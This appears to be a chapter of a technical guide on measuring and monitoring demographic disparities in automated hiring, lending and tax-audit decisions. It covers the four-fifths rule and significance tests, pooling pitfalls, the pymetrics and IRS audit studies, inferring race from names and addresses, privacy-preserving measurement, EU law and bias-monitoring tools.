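The employer's five positions together had 400 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and the model recommended 57% of them overall. The denominator is √(0.57 × 0.43 × (1/400 + 1/100)) = 0.055, so *z* = 0.15/0.055, or about 2.7. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large with this many applicants. For a single position, with 80 applicants from group A and 20 from group B, the same gap gives a *z* of only 1.2.

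Because *z* grows with the square root of the number of applicants, one position would need about three weeks at the same rates to pass 1.96. Three weeks is optimistic, because the observed gap varies by chance. If the true gap is 15 points, a test after three weeks will miss it more than 40% of the time, and detecting it four times out of five takes between five and six weeks. The 1.96 cut-off is also meant for a single check at a time fixed in advance, so an employer that checks every week until *z* crosses it will get more false alarms.

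A significant *z* shows that the gap is probably not zero, but not that the ratio is below 0.8. A 95% confidence interval for the employer's pooled ratio runs from about 0.60 to 0.94, so the employer can be fairly sure that the model recommends group B less often, but not that it fails the four-fifths rule. For one position in one week, the interval runs from 0.45 to 1.26, which is too wide to be much use.

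An early mathematical study, *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, found that the rule can produce large errors in both directions, and the employer's numbers illustrate this. Suppose the model recommended both groups at exactly 57%. In any week, a position with 80 applicants from group A and 20 from group B would have a ratio below 0.8 against group B about 17% of the time. With five such positions, at least one would fall below 0.8 in about six weeks out of ten. Conversely, a company that selects 60% of 2,000 applicants from one group and 51% of 2,000 from another passes with a ratio of 0.85, although *z* is 5.7 and the gap is 180 people. It is therefore best to report the ratio, its interval and the number of people affected together.

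The guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the guidelines, though still in effect, were unconstitutional (*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, 2026). The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in a final rule projected for November, to take effect in January 2027. Private plaintiffs could still sue, and the ratio could still be used to trigger an investigation, because the arithmetic does not depend on the guidelines.

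### How pooling hides harm

Combining positions gave the employer a larger sample and a clearer result. This worked because every position had the same gap. Suppose instead that an employer has two jobs, each with 100 applicants from each group.

| | Group A passes | Group B passes | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 1.33 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
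| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled figures are equal, but there is a large disparity against group A in job 1 and against group B in job 2. Neither disparity is likely to be due to chance, because *z* is about 3 in both. Group B applicants for job 2 gain nothing from the success of other group B applicants in job 1.

Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in no single job. Suppose a model passes 80% of applicants for job 1 and 20% for job 2, with the same rates in both groups. If most of group A applies for job 1 and most of group B for job 2, group A's pooled pass rate will be much higher. The model would not be responsible for that gap, although the employer might still want to know why the two groups apply for different jobs.

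A common compromise is to measure the gap within each position and then average the gaps. This removes the second problem but not the first, since opposite gaps still cancel. Squaring each position's *z* and adding the squares prevents the cancellation. In the two-job example the total is about 18, compared with an average of 2 if only chance were at work. An assessor who can take only one precaution should look at the positions separately. This also follows the EEOC's guidelines, under which impact is judged for the selection process for "a job".

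Under the guidelines, the agencies also will not normally examine each component of a hiring process if the final hires show no adverse impact. The employer's final hires could show none because recruiters favoured group B at interview and so made up for the model's recommendations. The group B applicants whom the model screened out would still have lost their chance, so an assessment of harm should also measure outcomes at the model's stage.

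### What the pymetrics study found

The pymetrics study is the largest demonstration of how much the unit of comparison matters. Bommasani and colleagues examined 4.2 million applications that about 3.4 million people made for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short games, which measured traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored at least 0.5.

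Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio to the white rate was about 0.90, for Black applicants, so the pooled data showed no adverse impact under the four-fifths rule.

The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and *z* was at least 1.96, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. This left 772 positions for Black applicants, of which 136 (17.6%) showed adverse impact, and 883 for Asian applicants, of which 75 (8.5%) did.

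Some of those findings will be false alarms, because the researchers ran hundreds of tests. If the models treated everyone alike, chance alone would still produce a *z* of at least 1.96 against Black applicants in about 2.5% of positions, or 19 of the 772. The number of false alarms could be somewhat higher, because each comparison is with whichever group did best, or lower, because the ratio must also be below 0.8, but it is still far short of 136.

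Bommasani and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions it flags. It ranks the tests from smallest to largest *p*-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. With *m* tests, it finds the last one in the ranking whose *p*-value is no more than 0.05 × rank/*m*, then flags that test and every test ranked before it. Suppose five positions have *p*-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.035, 0.2 and 0.6. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the correction flags two positions, while uncorrected tests would flag three.

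After the correction, 82 positions, or 10.6%, still showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and 47, or 5.3%, against Asian applicants. The corrected figures are the better estimate of how widespread the problem was. The uncorrected figures are also useful because, as the researchers point out, the EEOC may investigate an employer over a single position, and the employer cannot defend itself by citing the other 771.

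The affected positions were popular. They received 25.9% of applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives 26% as the share of applicants, but it is the share of applications. Less than a quarter of the affected positions accounted for 80% of the affected applications from Black applicants, so a vendor could have begun with those positions.

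Grouping positions by occupation was almost as misleading as pooling them all. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, yet 16.7% of individual positions showed adverse impact after correction. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation whose overall ratio fell below the threshold.

The study does not establish why the disparities arose. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed in an interview with Smith (2026, *Q&A*) that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk-taking by having applicants pop balloons, and people who have been poor may have learned to take fewer risks. Bana also suspected that the employees on whom pymetrics trained its models were not very diverse.

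Missing data are a more serious limit, because about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the harm, since the missing data led them to leave out many applicants and positions. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the ratio in any position could be too high or too low, as in New York's audits.

The data also come from one vendor with an unusual method, and they end in 2022. Some employers sorted applicants into three or five tiers instead of two. The researchers could not see whom the employers hired, or tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served them equally well, which matters in court. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

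### Applicants rejected everywhere

Analyzing each position separately cannot reveal what the study calls systemic rejection, in which one vendor's models reject the same person from every position they apply to. Of the people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, so the 4% rejected from all ten is about 20 people.

To test whether chance could explain this, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often applicants would be rejected everywhere they applied if each position kept its rejection rate but decided independently. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, and at that rate roughly 0.418⁴, or 3%, of applicants would receive four independent rejections. The researchers used each position's actual rate instead, and found that more applicants were rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce,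 for every number of applications.

Part of the explanation is that an applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so one poor session could count against them in every application during that time. The study also found 42 models in use at more than one company, although few applicants encountered the same model twice.

The researchers compared this result with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as they would be if the companies decided independently. The researchers suggest that the excess of such rejections at pymetrics may result from employers relying on one vendor.

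This comparison cannot separate the effect of shared software from the effect of applicants' quality, for which the study has no independent measure. The experimenters had designed their résumés to be equally appealing, and Bommasani and colleagues treated different résumés as one applicant if they shared details such as name, race and gender. Real applicants vary in quality, and a weak one could expect repeated rejection even from employers who never shared a vendor.

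A simulation addresses part of this objection. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939 of them. Each received a recommendation from at least 52 models, but people apply to only some positions. When the researchers limited each person to positions linked to their real applications through shared applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

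### Intersectional groups and small samples

Pooling demographic groups can hide a disparity, as pooling positions can. In the pymetrics data, only 1.8% of positions showed adverse impact against women, and those positions received 0.6% of women's applications. An audit by sex alone would have found almost no adverse impact. But 8.5% of positions showed adverse impact against Black women, and those positions received 43.8% of Black women's applications. The figures for Black men were 9.7% and 35.4%.

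Some of the increase comes from the method, because combining race and sex creates more groups, and each is compared with the most-selected one. The highest of eight rates will usually exceed the highest of four, partly by chance, which lowers the other groups' ratios. Even white men's average ratio was 0.92, compared with 0.96 for all white applicants. An assessor can reduce this effect by also comparing each group with everyone else, or with a group chosen in advance.

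Small groups are harder to compare. In one of the employer's positions, the model recommended 9 of 20 group B applicants. If ten of those applicants were women, the model might have recommended six men and three women. Group B men would then have the same recommendation rate as group A, and group B women would have half that rate. One different decision would change the women's rate by ten percentage points. If applicants were also divided by age and disability, most combinations would contain nobody in a given week.

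For small samples, the EEOC's guidelines suggest looking at a longer period or at results from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. Both bring back the risks of pooling, so the assessor should check that the model and the job are the same. For very small samples, an exact test such as Fisher's, which counts every possible way of distributing the same number of selections, is safer than the *z*-test. If the result is still unclear, the employer should report the counts and the interval rather than "no adverse impact", because a test on ten people could miss almost any disparity.

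### Can a ratio measure fairness?

The employer cannot tell from any statistic in this section whether its model is unfair. Group B's applicants might have less relevant experience, or the model might be penalising something irrelevant that many of them share, and the ratio would be 0.75 either way. For this reason, Raghavan and Kim object to using parity tests as the measure of fairness, especially when developers train models to pass them. The employer could raise its ratio to 0.8 and pass the four-fifths rule by recommending three more group B applicants a week, chosen at random. Its model would still be no better at recognising good applicants from group B.

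A disparity is only the start of the inquiry. In a US disparate-impact case, the employer can respond by showing that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would meet the employer's needs with less disparity. Those questions take evidence and judgement, and the ratio is needed to identify which practices to examine.

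The Office of Legal Counsel makes nearly the opposite complaint, that looking at such figures pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its example is the New Haven, Connecticut, fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. This danger is real, but it comes from how an employer responds to a disparity. The employer could instead look for a screening criterion unrelated to the job and remove it. Even the Office of Legal Counsel would let courts use disparities as evidence when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination, which requires measuring them.

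## Finding out which group people belong to

The employer in the example can calculate its impact ratio because applicants state their group on a separate form. Many organisations have no such form, and the law sometimes forbids one. US lenders may not discriminate by race, but for credit other than mortgages they generally may not collect data on applicants' race, as Xin, Hooker and Huang explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, collects no data on race.

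An assessor who doesn't know which group people belong to can ask them, match them to official records, have observers judge their group from their appearance, or infer it from their name and address. Some methods let the assessor compute totals without seeing any individual's data.

### Asking people and matching records

Asking people directly is usually best because they know their own background, and for characteristics such as disability, it may be the only practical way. But many people don't answer. About 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race.

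Non-response distorts the measurement most when people's willingness to answer depends on the decision. Suppose the employer asked applicants for their group after telling them the result. Everyone in group A answered, but only 80% of the recommended applicants in group B and 60% of the rejected ones did. The employer would know of 36 recommended and 33 rejected applicants from group B, a recommendation rate of 52% instead of 45%. Its impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.87 without any change in the model. The employer should therefore ask before it decides, and keep the answers where neither the recruiters nor the model can see them. Some bias may remain, since people who expect discrimination may be the least willing to answer.

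Official records can fill some gaps. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) matched US taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, which includes self-reported race. They found a unique match for 47%, about 2.5 million records. Such matching misses people who have moved or never registered, so it is safer to use the matched records to check another method than to rely on them alone.

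Observers can record the race they perceive someone to be, in person or from a photo. Their answer may differ from the person's own, but it is arguably the better measure when the decision-maker also judges race by appearance, as a landlord might. It is less suitable for a model that never receives a picture.

### Inferring race from a name and address

When nobody has asked, the usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group, using two sets of census figures. One gives the racial make-up of people with each common surname. From the other, the assessor works out what share of each group's national population lives in the person's area. For surname *s*, area *g* and group *r*, the formula is

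P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / the sum of the same product over all groups.

Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black, 60% are White and 10% belong to other groups. Suppose also that a Black person is four times as likely as anyone else to live in a particular area.

| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from the surname | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
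| Relative chance of living in the area | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Product divided by the total, 1.90 | 63% | 32% | 5% |

The address changes the most likely group from White to Black, but the method still gives a more than one in three chance that the person isn't Black.

The formula uses the chance that a member of each group lives in the area, shown in the second row. This is easy to confuse with each group's share of the area's residents. If the country is 12% Black, 58% White and 30% other, the residents of this area are about 35% Black, 43% White and 22% other. Multiplying the surname probabilities by those shares would count the small size of the national Black population twice, giving an incorrect 28% chance that the person is Black.

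BISG also assumes that, within a racial group, surname and place of residence are unrelated. This is only roughly true. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. Relatives who share a surname may also live near each other. A common extension, BIFSG, also uses first names and needs a similar assumption about them.

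### How accurate the inference is

Xin and colleagues applied BIFSG to 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose self-reported race they knew, and labelled each voter with their most likely race. Based on their counts, 81% of the labels were correct. Errors were much more common for Black voters. The method labelled 65% of them as Black and 32% as White.

Accuracy also depends on whether the census lists the name. The latest tables, published in April 2026, cover 156,620 surnames and about 90% of the population. For anyone else, standard BISG relies on the address. According to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026), this affects 16% to 18% of Asian voters and 10% to 12% of Hispanic voters in North Carolina and Florida, but only 6% to 11% of white voters. Dasanaike and Imai trained a model to estimate the probabilities for unlisted names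 based on how similar they are to other names. A version that uses the full name improved predictions the most, particularly for Hispanic and Asian voters.

Marriage causes another problem, because many women take their husband's surname. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used voter files from six states and found that BIFSG correctly labelled 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. In North Carolina, where old files show earlier surnames, BIFSG correctly labelled 10.9% of Hispanic women who had taken the surname of a partner of another race when it used their current surname, and 50.6% when it used their earlier one. An assessor who compares Asian or Hispanic women with men of the same race should therefore use earlier surnames where possible.

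Most countries don't publish the tables that BISG needs. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces them with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write, combined with data on where the groups live. The method gave accurate probabilities in tests on US voters and on religious sects in Lebanon. It makes inferring people's group technically possible in many more countries, whether or not the law there allows it.

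### Why labels and probabilities give different answers

Once each person has a probability of belonging to each group, the assessor can assign everyone to their most likely group and compare the groups. Or the assessor can weight people by their probabilities, so that someone with a 63% chance of being Black counts with a weight of 0.63 in the Black group and 0.37 in the non-Black group. The two methods can give very different results.

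*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a lender that serves two areas of 100 people each. The richer area has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer area has the reverse. The assessor knows only where people live, and so labels everyone in the richer area as group A and everyone in the poorer area as group B. The table shows the gap in approval rates, in percentage points, for this example and two variations on it.

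| Lender's policy | True gap | Labels | Weights | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the richer area and nobody in the poorer one | 40 | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| Approves 80% of A and 50% of B in both areas | 30 | 12 | 5 | 30 |
| Approves 90% of A and 70% of B in the richer area, 60% of A and 40% of B in the poorer one | 32 | 38 | 15 | 95 |

The last column is an estimate that Elzayn and colleagues use, found by drawing a straight line through the approval rates. Under the third policy, the lender approves 84% of people where group B makes up 30% of residents, and 46% where it makes up 70%. Approval falls 38 points as group B's share rises 40 points, so extending the line from a share of 0% to 100% gives a gap of 95 points.

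Weighting gives the correct gap under the first policy because the lender treats neighbours alike, whatever their group. Among people with the same name and address, if group A does better than group B, weighting understates the gap, and if B does better, it overstates it. The straight line gives the correct gap under the second policy, where only the group matters. The line overstates the gap if people of the same group do worse in areas where more of group B lives, and it gives an impossible answer under the first policy.

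Labels can overstate or understate a gap because both problems affect them. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications where race was known, inferring it only from the applicant's location. Labels overstated the racial gaps in approval and weights understated them. A stricter cut-off for assigning a label tended to make the overstatement worse. The direction can vary even within one dataset. When Xin and colleagues compared car insurance premiums in North Carolina, labels overstated the gap between Black and White voters by 29% and understated the gap between Asian and White voters by 14%.

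Better predictions reduce these errors but don't remove them. Chasalow and colleagues prove that, within one area, even labels based on perfectly estimated probabilities understate the gap if names have no separate connection with the outcome. The measured gap shrinks in proportion to the share of people the labels get wrong.

McCartan and colleagues developed a correction called BIRDiE, which assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. In North Carolina, the gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points. The standard BISG method estimated it at 24.1 points, and BIRDiE at 48.5. The assumption can fail. Asian women who share the surname of a partner of another race differ politically from other Asian women, and Dasanaike found that BIRDiE nearly doubled the gap in party support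 between Asian women and men.

### Reporting a range

If no single estimate is reliable, the assessor can report a range. Elzayn and colleagues prove that the true gap lies between the weighted estimate and the straight-line estimate if two conditions hold. Among people with the same estimated probability, the group that does worse overall must still do worse. Within each group, people with a higher estimated probability of belonging to the worse-off group must also do worse. The third lending policy satisfies both conditions, and its true gap of 32 points lies between the two estimates of 15 and 95.

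That range is too wide to be much use. The ratio of its lower figure to its upper one depends only on how well the probabilities separate the groups. The ratio is 16% under all three lending policies, because an address alone is weak evidence, whereas it was about 60% in the tax study. An assessor can calculate this ratio before looking at any decisions, and should look for better data if it is very low.

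### Racial disparity in US tax audits

Elzayn and colleagues examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited about 780,000. They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black using BIFSG, which is based on first name, surname and census block group (an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people). They had all three for 73% of returns and used whatever was available for the rest.

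The weighted estimate of the audit rate was 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The straight-line estimate was 1.71% and 0.36%, a gap of 1.34 points. If the truth lies between these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

The researchers checked the two conditions using the matched North Carolina records, and both held for taxpayers as a whole. The gap by self-reported race in that sample was 0.84 points, or 1.28 after they adjusted the sample to resemble the country. Both figures are within the national range.

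The check also showed where the range might be wrong. The researchers could not confirm the second condition for taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. Their range for this group was 0.10 to 0.18 points, but the gap in North Carolina was 0.20, or 0.27 after adjustment. Without a sample of people whose race was known, they could not have noticed the discrepancy. An alternative method by Kallus, Mao and Zhou makes weaker assumptions, but here it could not even show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others.

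About 70% of the gap came from differences in audit rates among people who claim the credit. The researchers estimated these rates at 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others. Unequal treatment of identical returns is unlikely to explain the difference, since the IRS does not know taxpayers' race and largely automates the selection of claimants for audit.

Researchers used returns that the IRS had audited at random to simulate other ways of choosing which tax credit claimants to audit. Choosing those who had underpaid the most tax in total would have meant auditing 0.74% of Black claimants and 1.63% of others. Choosing those who had overclaimed the most in tax credits would have meant auditing 2.31% of Black claimants and 1.23% of others. The IRS's main programme for these audits looked for overclaimed credits. Black claimants more often made errors about which children they could claim,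 while the people who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

The choice of what to look for produced much of the disparity, as it did with the American health algorithm that predicted costs instead of need. Changing that choice would cost the IRS more, because an audit of a claimant with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. However, the researchers estimate that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost.

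### Measuring disparity without exposing individuals

An assessor rarely needs to know any one person's race, only the totals for each group. Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, launched in 2020 with the civil rights group Color Of Change, measures whether guests of some races have more trouble booking. An outside contractor looks at guests' first names and profile photos and records the race it perceives. Airbnb removes account details and makes the remaining data less precise until each record looks the same as several others, which is called k-anonymity. This protects guests from anyone trying to link a race label to an account.

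In 2022 Airbnb reported that guests perceived as Black had succeeded in 91.4% of their booking attempts in 2021, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. The ratio of the two rates is 0.97, which would easily pass the four-fifths rule, but attempts by guests perceived as Black failed almost one and a half times as often.

If each record must match at least four others to protect privacy, and only three guests share some combination of details, the company has to blur or drop those details. The smallest groups therefore lose the most information. The matching records must also include more than one race, or they would reveal each guest's race. Changing labels to achieve this would tend to pull the measured gap towards zero.

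Partnership on AI's report *Eyes Off My Data* examines IDs in Wallet, a feature that lets people in some US states add an identity card to an iPhone. Apple wanted to know whether some groups had more trouble adding their cards. It used federated statistics, in which the data stays on each phone and is analysed there, so no central database of individual records exists. It also used differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can identify a person from the results. Users had to opt in, and Apple limited retention to 90 days.

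A simple version of this technique shows how much precision is lost to noise. Suppose 5% of people in a group fail to add their card, and each phone reports the truth with a probability of three in four and the opposite otherwise. About 27.5% of phones will then report a failure. If nobody had failed, false reports would still produce 25%, so the assessor subtracts 25 points and divides by 0.5 to recover the 5%. A single report reveals little, but the estimate varies by chance about four times as much as it would without the noise, so the assessor needs about 17 times as many people to get the same precision. Apple's settings may reduce precision by more or less than this, but any such scheme will be least precise for small groups. An opt-in scheme also misses everyone who declines, and more data from willing users won't correct for that.

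### What European law allows

EU data protection law treats ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which organisations may process only under a listed exception, such as explicit consent. Sex and age are not special categories, so comparing men and women is legally easier than comparing ethnic groups. Inferring sensitive characteristics from other data may not avoid the restriction, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which reveal such a characteristic indirectly can also be in a special category.

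The AI Act's exception for bias checks, now in Article 4a, covered only providers of high-risk systems until the July 2026 amendment extended it to deployers. The safeguards date from the original Act. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must restrict reuse and access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

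Two of these conditions complicate continuous monitoring. An organisation that must delete the data after correcting a bias may later need to collect them again to check whether the bias has returned. The ban on access by other parties could also rule out an arrangement like Airbnb's, in which a contractor assigns the labels.

### Whether to collect the data at all

Collecting data on people's ethnicity or sexual orientation puts them at risk if the data leaks, or if a later owner or government finds another use for it. Partnership on AI also counts it as a harm when an organisation puts people in the wrong category or uses their data in ways they did not expect. Asking for consent gives job applicants limited protection, because they may fear that refusing to answer will count against them. If the organisation infers the answer instead, applicants avoid the question but lose the choice,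 and they may never learn what the organisation guessed, so they cannot correct it. The experts whom Partnership on AI consulted about Apple's method concluded that protecting privacy was not enough to deal with these risks.

The tax study is the best argument for collecting data on race. The IRS collected none, yet it audited Black taxpayers about three to five times as often as others. The lack of data didn't prevent the disparity and made it much harder to find. The researchers also needed voters' self-reported race to check their estimates, so even inference works best when somebody has collected real data.

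The case for collecting this data is stronger for decisions as important as a job, a loan or a tax audit, provided that the people and models making the decisions cannot see it. The organisation should also have committed to acting on the results, since otherwise people take the risk of sharing their data without any benefit. The employer in the example should keep its separate form and ask every applicant to fill it in before the model scores them. If many leave it blank, the employer can report how much the missing answers could change the ratio, as with New York's audits, before it considers guessing applicants' race.

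## Recording decisions and choosing a monitoring tool

The employer in the example now has each applicant's group on a separate form. To monitor its model, it also needs a record of every decision. It should decide what to record before the first application arrives, because many details can't be recovered later. For instance, once a vendor has replaced its model, it may be impossible to find out what score the old one gave an applicant.

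### What each record must hold

| Field | What the employer can't find out without it |
|---|---|
| Applicant key (a random number, not a name) | Which group and which later outcome belong to this decision, and whether the model rejected the same person elsewhere |
| Time | Whether a gap is new, growing or confined to certain days |
| Model version | Whether a change in the gap followed an update |
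| Position (for a lender, the product) | Whether one job has a gap that the total hides |
| Score | Whether rejected applicants narrowly missed the cut-off, and what a different cut-off would do |
| Threshold | Whether the gap changed because scores changed or because someone moved the cut-off |
| Model's recommendation | Whether the model itself favours one group |
| Human decision, with the reason for any override | Whether recruiters narrow the gap, widen it or simply follow the model |
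| Group, in a separate store | Whether there is any gap at all |
| Later outcome | Whether the model makes more mistakes about one group |

The employer can fill in the last field only later, if at all.

### Where the monitor attaches

The easiest place to attach a monitor is the model's endpoint, the address where other software sends an application and gets back a score. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Clarify Model Bias Monitor* describes a setup for Amazon's cloud customers in which the endpoint saves a copy of every call and the monitor reads those copies together with a separate store of outcome labels. Labels often arrive late, so customers can delay each check, according to AWS's *Schedule Bias Drift Monitoring Jobs*.

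A monitor at the endpoint covers only the model's output. Suppose the vendor repairs the employer's model so that it recommends 60% of each group, or 240 people from group A and 60 from group B. Recruiters then reject 24 of the recommended applicants from group A and 18 from group B. Now 54% of group A and 42% of group B go forward, an impact ratio of 0.78, but the monitor still shows a ratio of 1. The employer therefore has to log the recruiters' final decisions as well as the model's recommendations. It should also log applications that no recruiter opened, or the final rates will omit those people.

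### Snapshots and scheduled checks

Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* and AI Fairness 360's *Getting Started* explain two free software libraries that compare groups in a table of past decisions. Each library assesses the data only when an analyst loads it and runs the code, which is enough for an annual audit. Fairlearn recommends showing the number of people in each group beside the rates, so that readers can spot groups too small to judge. AI Fairness 360 can also search for subgroups that do especially badly, including ones the assessor hasn't thought to check, such as older women applying for night shifts. The employer could run either library every night but would have to build the schedule and alerts itself.

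Amazon's SageMaker Clarify can measure bias on a schedule. In an example from AWS's *Bias drift for models in production*, it calculates a bias measure every two days from the previous two days' decisions, and the customer sets an allowed range of −0.1 to 0.1. It also calculates a confidence interval for the measure and sends an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range.

This rule works best with large samples. If the measure is the demographic parity difference, the employer's 15-point gap over one week has a 95% interval of about 4 to 26 points. That interval overlaps the allowed range, so Clarify would send no alert. If the true gap stayed at 15 points, weekly checks would produce an alert in only about one week in seven, because each check uses only that week's data. If one check covered five weeks at the same rates, the interval would lie just outside the allowed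 range and Clarify would send an alert.

TrustyAI, a monitor in Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform, uses a simpler rule. According to Red Hat's *Monitoring model bias*, it calculates the difference over a fixed number of recent decisions and compares it with a range of −0.1 to 0.1, without an interval. It would flag the employer's gap after one week, but it would also flag an unbiased model in about 7% of weeks. Red Hat suggests that users can attribute a gap inside the range to factors such as sample size, which is poor advice for a large sample. Its example uses 5,000 decisions, and if two groups had 2,500 each, chance would almost never produce a gap of 9 points, which is still inside the range.

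A figure that is recalculated often can still include old decisions. Alauda, another company that offers the tool, gives five seconds as an example interval in its guide *Deploy TrustyAI Service*. With 500 applicants a week, the tool would recalculate about 240 times for each new applicant, and a batch of 5,000 decisions would go back ten weeks. Red Hat also has users choose the protected attribute from the model's own fields, so an employer that rightly hides this attribute from its model would need another way to supply it to the tool.

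Monitoring tools can also become unavailable to new customers. Clarify's scheduled checks run through Model Monitor, which closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics*. Existing customers can keep using it. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* directs everyone else to open-source components, some of which have default alerts for falling accuracy and changes in the input data. Customers have to define their own thresholds for fairness, so those who install only the defaults might not be alerted when their model becomes less fair.

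Some large companies build their own tools. Facebook, now Meta, launched Fairness Flow in 2018. Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021) describes how engineers supply predictions, outcome labels and group membership, and receive a report or a recurring measurement. The tool can also check the people who label content by comparing their labels with experts' labels. This shows whether labellers differ from experts because the content is hard to judge or because they apply a different standard to one group. An employer could check its recruiters in the same way. In 2021 product teams could choose whether to use Fairness Flow, and Facebook acknowledged that the tool could not resolve fairness concerns on its own.

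### Comparing scores instead of decisions

Counting recommendations can miss a difference in scores between groups. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5. Four applicants from group A score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and four from group B score 0.6, 0.55, 0.4 and 0.3. The model recommends two applicants from each group, but recruiters who start with the highest scores will read the two from group A first.

Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, propose a measure that would pick this up without outcome labels. It ranks the scores within each group, divides each ranking into the same number of equal bins, and subtracts one group's average score from the other's in each bin:

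gap in bin *b* = average score of A in *b* − average score of B in *b*.

With two bins, the gap in this example is 0.275 in the top half and zero in the bottom half.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the measure on an invented model that predicted salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second day, a simulated bug removed women's postgraduate degrees from the data, which cut $20,000 from the predicted salary of each woman who had one. The average gap went from $156 to $8,677 against women. That increase is hard to reconcile with the set-up, since only a fifth of job seekers had such a degree and the bug should therefore have lowered women's average by about $4,000, although a gap of that size would also stand out on a chart.

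The researchers also tried conventional measures, counting a predicted salary above $50,000, $100,000 or $200,000 as the favourable decision. The impact ratio fell below 0.8 only at $200,000, and the difference in rates never reached their alert level of 20 percentage points. This comparison makes FairCanary look better than it should, because the missed alerts were due more to the alert levels than to the measures. With about 10,000 men and 10,000 women a day, a *z*-test would have found a significant gap at all three salaries. A gap in scores doesn't show which group was better qualified, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend using their measure alongside others that rely on outcomes.

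The table compares these tools with FairMon, a monitor that Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) built so that users can write their own rules.

| Tool | What it computes | How often | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Selection and error rates by group | When someone runs it | Decisions, groups, outcome labels |
| AI Fairness 360 | Similar measures, and a search for disadvantaged subgroups | When someone runs it | The same, as a table |
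| SageMaker Clarify | A chosen bias measure with a confidence interval | On a schedule, such as hourly or every two days | Saved calls, groups, outcome labels |
| TrustyAI | Demographic parity difference or impact ratio | On a schedule, as often as every few seconds | Decisions, with group as a model field |
| Fairness Flow (internal to Meta) | Performance by group, for models and human labellers | Once or repeatedly | Predictions, groups, outcome labels |
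| FairCanary | Gap in scores at each rank | At intervals the operator sets | Scores and groups |
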